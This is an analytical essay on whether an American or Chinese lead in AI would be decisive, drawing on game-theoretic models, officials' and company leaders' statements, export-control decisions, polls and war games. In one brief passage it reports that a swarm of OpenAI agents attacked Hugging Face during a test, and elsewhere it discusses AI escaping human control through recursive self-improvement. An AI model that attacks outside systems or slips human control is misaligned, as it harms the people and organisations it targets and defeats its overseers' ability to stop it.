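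Selection also distorts the sample, possibly in both directions. Historians write about the leads that mattered and leave out the many inventions that gave nobody an advantage, which makes leads look more important than they usually are. But a list of rivalries between great powers omits peoples who lost so badly that they never became great powers. Adding colonial conquests would considerably raise the share of cases that ended in lasting dominance. Whether to add them depends on whether the gap between the United States and China could become as wide as the gap between colonizers and the peoples they conquered.

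People who expect an AI lead to last argue that AI differs from every earlier technology because it can improve itself. The difference is real, but earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, since machine tools made better machine tools and engineers use computers to design faster computers. Those loops were slow, though, and they depended on people who could move abroad, publish or teach a rival's students. Automated research could make the loop faster and remove its dependence on people.

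An estimate can draw on the historical record and still allow for the possibility that AI research becomes self-reinforcing. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it becomes so self-reinforcing that a small lead brings lasting dominance 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that otherwise AI resembles past technologies, and a lead brings dominance 5 per cent of the time. The overall chance of dominance is then 16 per cent, and three quarters of that comes from the self-reinforcing case. These numbers are illustrative, but with any similar numbers, better evidence on whether AI research can keep reinforcing itself would change the total much more than further study of old rivalries.

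## What American and Chinese decision-makers believe a lead is worth

Nobody yet knows whether AI research can keep reinforcing itself, so governments have to act on what they believe, and even a mistaken belief in a decisive lead can start a race. In Frelinger and Mueller's account, states would race because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

### One believer can be enough

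In their game, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way, and they list differing perceptions among the complications they left out. Differing perceptions are easy to add. As before, first place is worth 10, a cautious country finishes first 30 per cent of the time against one that accelerates, and any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by 1. A "believer" thinks second place is worth 2, and a "sceptic" thinks it is worth 9.

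The believer accelerates whatever the sceptic does. The sceptic would prefer mutual restraint, which it values at 9.5, but the believer's choice rules that out. The sceptic bears the shared loss whether or not it races, and it expects 8.5 from racing and 8.3 from holding back, so it races too.

Two governments that doubt an AI lead would be decisive can also race by mistake, if each is sure enough that the other believes it would be. Each government's statements about winning can therefore affect the other's choice, even if neither means them.

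However, the sceptic has only a weak motive to race, because it gains just 0.2 by doing so. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second country's acceleration might add to the danger. If it raised the shared loss from 1 to 1.3, the sceptic would not race.

### A sceptic that refuses to follow

Roussel and colleagues' model includes this extra danger because the risk depends on the winner's precautions. They leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas can handle them, since a state's best reply depends only on its own beliefs and its rival's choice. The table shows how bad a state must think catastrophe is, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before it will pause while its rival races. It uses their 15 per cent risk and a noise of 0.1.

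| What the state believes | 0.1 ahead | Level | 0.1 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1) | 4.3 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Loser keeps 70 per cent (W = 0.3) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Suppose two evenly matched states both think catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If one believes the winner takes all and expects its rival to race, it races. The other believes the loser keeps 70 per cent, so it pauses even though its rival is racing, and one state's winner-take-all belief is enough to produce a one-sided race.

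That is only slightly safer. The racing state wins about 82 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. If the cautious state starts 0.1 ahead, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. A sceptical state that stays out of the race still faces most of the danger, so it has good reason to try to change the believer's mind.

### What American officials say and do

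American officials often talk as if a lead in AI would be decisive. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, said that a country behind China on AI would be behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is the condition for a prisoner's dilemma in the RAND game.

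In September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that winning would help address the risks. This is the motive Tan identified, in which a state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's sees AI's dangers as a reason to move faster. Trump then described the call for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

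The official strategy is less extreme than these remarks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" would gain economic and military benefits. By that measure, a country wins through market share and technical standards, and reaching a threshold first matters less.

This may explain why Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. Colin Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, attributes the decision to a belief that selling "good enough" chips would earn revenue and spread American standards without endangering the American edge in innovation. A government that expected a lead of a few months to bring permanent dominance would have little reason to sell its rival chips that could shorten that lead.

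The administration has also acted on shared risks. In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down, and Trump backed more data centres when he announced the accord (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*). The measures suggest that officials take accidents seriously, but not that officials would slow AI development to prevent them.

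### Company leaders and the price of caution

Amodei values a lead highly but also wants to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

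Amodei values a lead partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. He wants to pace frontier AI development without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he continues to support export controls.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by about four to eight months. The United States could not slow down for a year or two and stay ahead unless its lead grew or China slowed down too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and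 show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

Amodei's proposals also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Since this is the process most likely to make a lead permanent, his proposal to restrain it is fairly good evidence that he fears losing control at least as much as he values a larger lead.

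OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further in what they said. On 30 November 2026, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Taken literally, this means they value human control above anything they could gain by winning. But they proposed an agreement among companies, so their statement does not show that OpenAI would stop if its rivals kept going.

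Company statements about leads also serve commercial purposes. In a 2023 pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The lead has passed between companies repeatedly since then, and rivals still follow within months. Trade groups and lobbyists have used competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would also spare their members the cost of complying with those laws.

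### Adoption first, or AGI first?

The Chinese government's best-known AI policy, the "AI Plus" initiative, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for it in August 2025, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models a few months behind the best.

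This fits Kahl's description of China as applying slightly less advanced but cheaper AI to machines, factories and infrastructure. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that China may be focusing more on adoption while the United States focuses on the frontier. If so, China may value second place highly, as the sceptic does in the adapted game.

There is also evidence that China wants AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI and its risks. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made AGI the company's main objective and announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

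Wu's plan shows that a large Chinese company is racing, but it is weak evidence of a state crash programme. The sum is small compared with the trillions of dollars that Kahl says American technology companies plan to spend. Chinese developers publish most of their leading models, and many rent chips abroad on commercial terms. A government determined to reach AGI first would more likely concentrate its chips in a few projects and keep the results secret. The Chinese government could be doing this secretly, but the country's chip shortage limits how large such a programme could be.

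The chip shortage also makes China's beliefs hard to infer, because a country with too few chips to win at the frontier would emphasise adoption even if it believed the winner takes all. Large imports of H200 chips would provide a partial test. If Beijing directed most of them to a national effort to train frontier models, its present restraint would look like a result of scarcity. If most went to factories and ordinary services, that would strengthen the case that it values adoption more than a lead at the frontier.

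Chinese state media described the American proposals for a slowdown as a strategy of containment, according to Hsiao. Amodei combines his plan with export controls and wants the United States to stay ahead, so a rival could reasonably read it as an offer to make the race safer while keeping China in second place. The safety concerns may still be sincere, but the offer gives China little reason to believe American leaders would accept a tie.

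### Is it a race?

People who think a lead could be decisive mainly base this on the prospect of AI that improves itself. Some of them expect such a lead to result in a settlement. Aschenbrenner suggests that once an American victory is clear, the United States should offer China non-interference and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits if China accepts limits on the technology's spread. Amadori and colleagues note that people with such hopes rarely predict with confidence that democracies will win, and instead present staying ahead as a way to improve the odds.

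Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that there is no single race. The United States leads in frontier models and computing power, but China could lead in other areas, such as robots and factories. He expects an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity in which each country is ahead in some areas. This is a persuasive account of AI today. It would stop being true if superintelligence could quickly design better robots and factories than any rival's, because a lead in models would then produce leads in the other areas.

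Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line. The United States won the space race when it landed people on the Moon, but military AI has no equivalent moment. Because knowledge leaks, a leader's advances also help its rivals. A lasting victory would require conquering the other country, permanently disabling its AI research or threatening it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who promise to win should say whether they intend to do any of these.

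They also answer the argument from self-improvement. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own AI began to improve itself. But rivals would not necessarily catch up, because a follower that improves only as fast as the leader stays the same distance behind. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. Their case on superintelligence therefore depends more on its danger than on doubts about how much the winner would gain.

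In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen discusses the view of Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones built superintelligence. Wang thinks the United States might then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were decisive immediately. Roggeveen responds that being first with the bomb mattered a great deal during the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth may have mattered much less during the Cold War. He thinks the value of an AI lead depends on how powerful AI becomes as a weapon and on whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle. This is close to Powell's argument that a rival's gain matters when the rival can benefit from using it in war.

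Another criticism is that advocates leave the mechanism vague. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's wish to lead in a technology that might escape control. His questions are good, but one can consistently think that losing to a rival and losing control would both be terrible. In Roussel's model, that combination can make a mutual pause stable while leaving each side afraid to pause alone.

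Wang, Kahl, and Arbel and Tokson wrote by May 2026, before the acceleration of AI research that Amodei dates to about that summer. Faster research makes a self-reinforcing lead more plausible than it was when they wrote, provided it helps the leader more than its rivals.

### What words and actions reveal

A politician who believes the winner of an AI race takes all will say so, but so will one who wants votes, fewer regulations or money for data centres. Suppose 90 per cent of believers and 80 per cent of non-believers would say it. If we start with an even chance that a politician is a believer, hearing the statement should raise that chance only to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of believers but only 20 per cent of non-believers would take some action that requires a sacrifice, seeing that action should raise the same even chance to 75 per cent.

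RAND's report on decisive economic advantage notes that choices about research spending, supply chains, diffusion and international coordination may each rest on a different assumption about whether a lead will last. Decision-makers' actions can therefore reveal beliefs they haven't stated, though most actions have more than one explanation.

| Action | Belief it fits | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
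| US limits on chip sales to China | A lead in computing power is worth lost exports | Wish to slow China's armed forces generally |
| US approval of H200 sales | Market share matters more than a few months' lead | Revenue, or bargaining over trade |
| Anthropic's ban on customers with Chinese majority owners | A lead is worth lost revenue | Protection against copying |
| Anthropic's training delay | Safety is worth a few weeks of the lead | Reputation |
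| Open release of Chinese models | Wide use is worth more than secrecy | Too few chips to serve customers directly |

Chhabra (2025) described Anthropic's ban in testimony to the US Senate. The ban is useful evidence of what the company believes because the company loses sales by imposing it. Chhabra also testified that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That statement is weaker evidence, because chip controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors. A Fudan University centre has examined Anthropic's policy positions for commercial and political motives, and such motives are a reason to give more weight to the sales the company gives up than to its statements.

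Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The sacrifice may be modest, since Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The decision shows that Anthropic will give up some weeks of progress, but not how much more it would give up if a Chinese rival were about to overtake it.

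Decision-makers reveal their beliefs when they accept losses to act on them, but those beliefs can still be wrong. A contributor to Lawfare argues that chip controls failed to open a lasting capability gap and may have helped to close it. The article's evidence includes the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Their share of usage grew from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. This is strong evidence of adoption, but users may choose those models because they are cheap, and the capability gap might have been even smaller without the controls.

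### Polls and war games

Roussel and colleagues use polls to argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. In 2023, 61 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened humanity's future, and 43 per cent of people in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that it might cause human extinction. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe. The institute campaigns for a ban on the same terms.

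These polls show widespread concern, but they do not establish a trend because their questions differed, and none of the questions covered what finishing first would be worth. Public concern also does not reliably become policy. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of growing official concern, but President Trump revoked it soon after returning to office.

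War games come closer to measuring the beliefs of people who advise governments. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

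This supports the link between believing in a decisive lead and wanting to race, although people who already favour aggressive policies may also be more willing to believe that a lead is decisive. An exercise could separate these two explanations by telling randomly assigned groups that the follower will catch up in six months, in five years or never, and comparing what they recommend. Including both American and Chinese participants would also show whether the two sides respond differently to the same lead.
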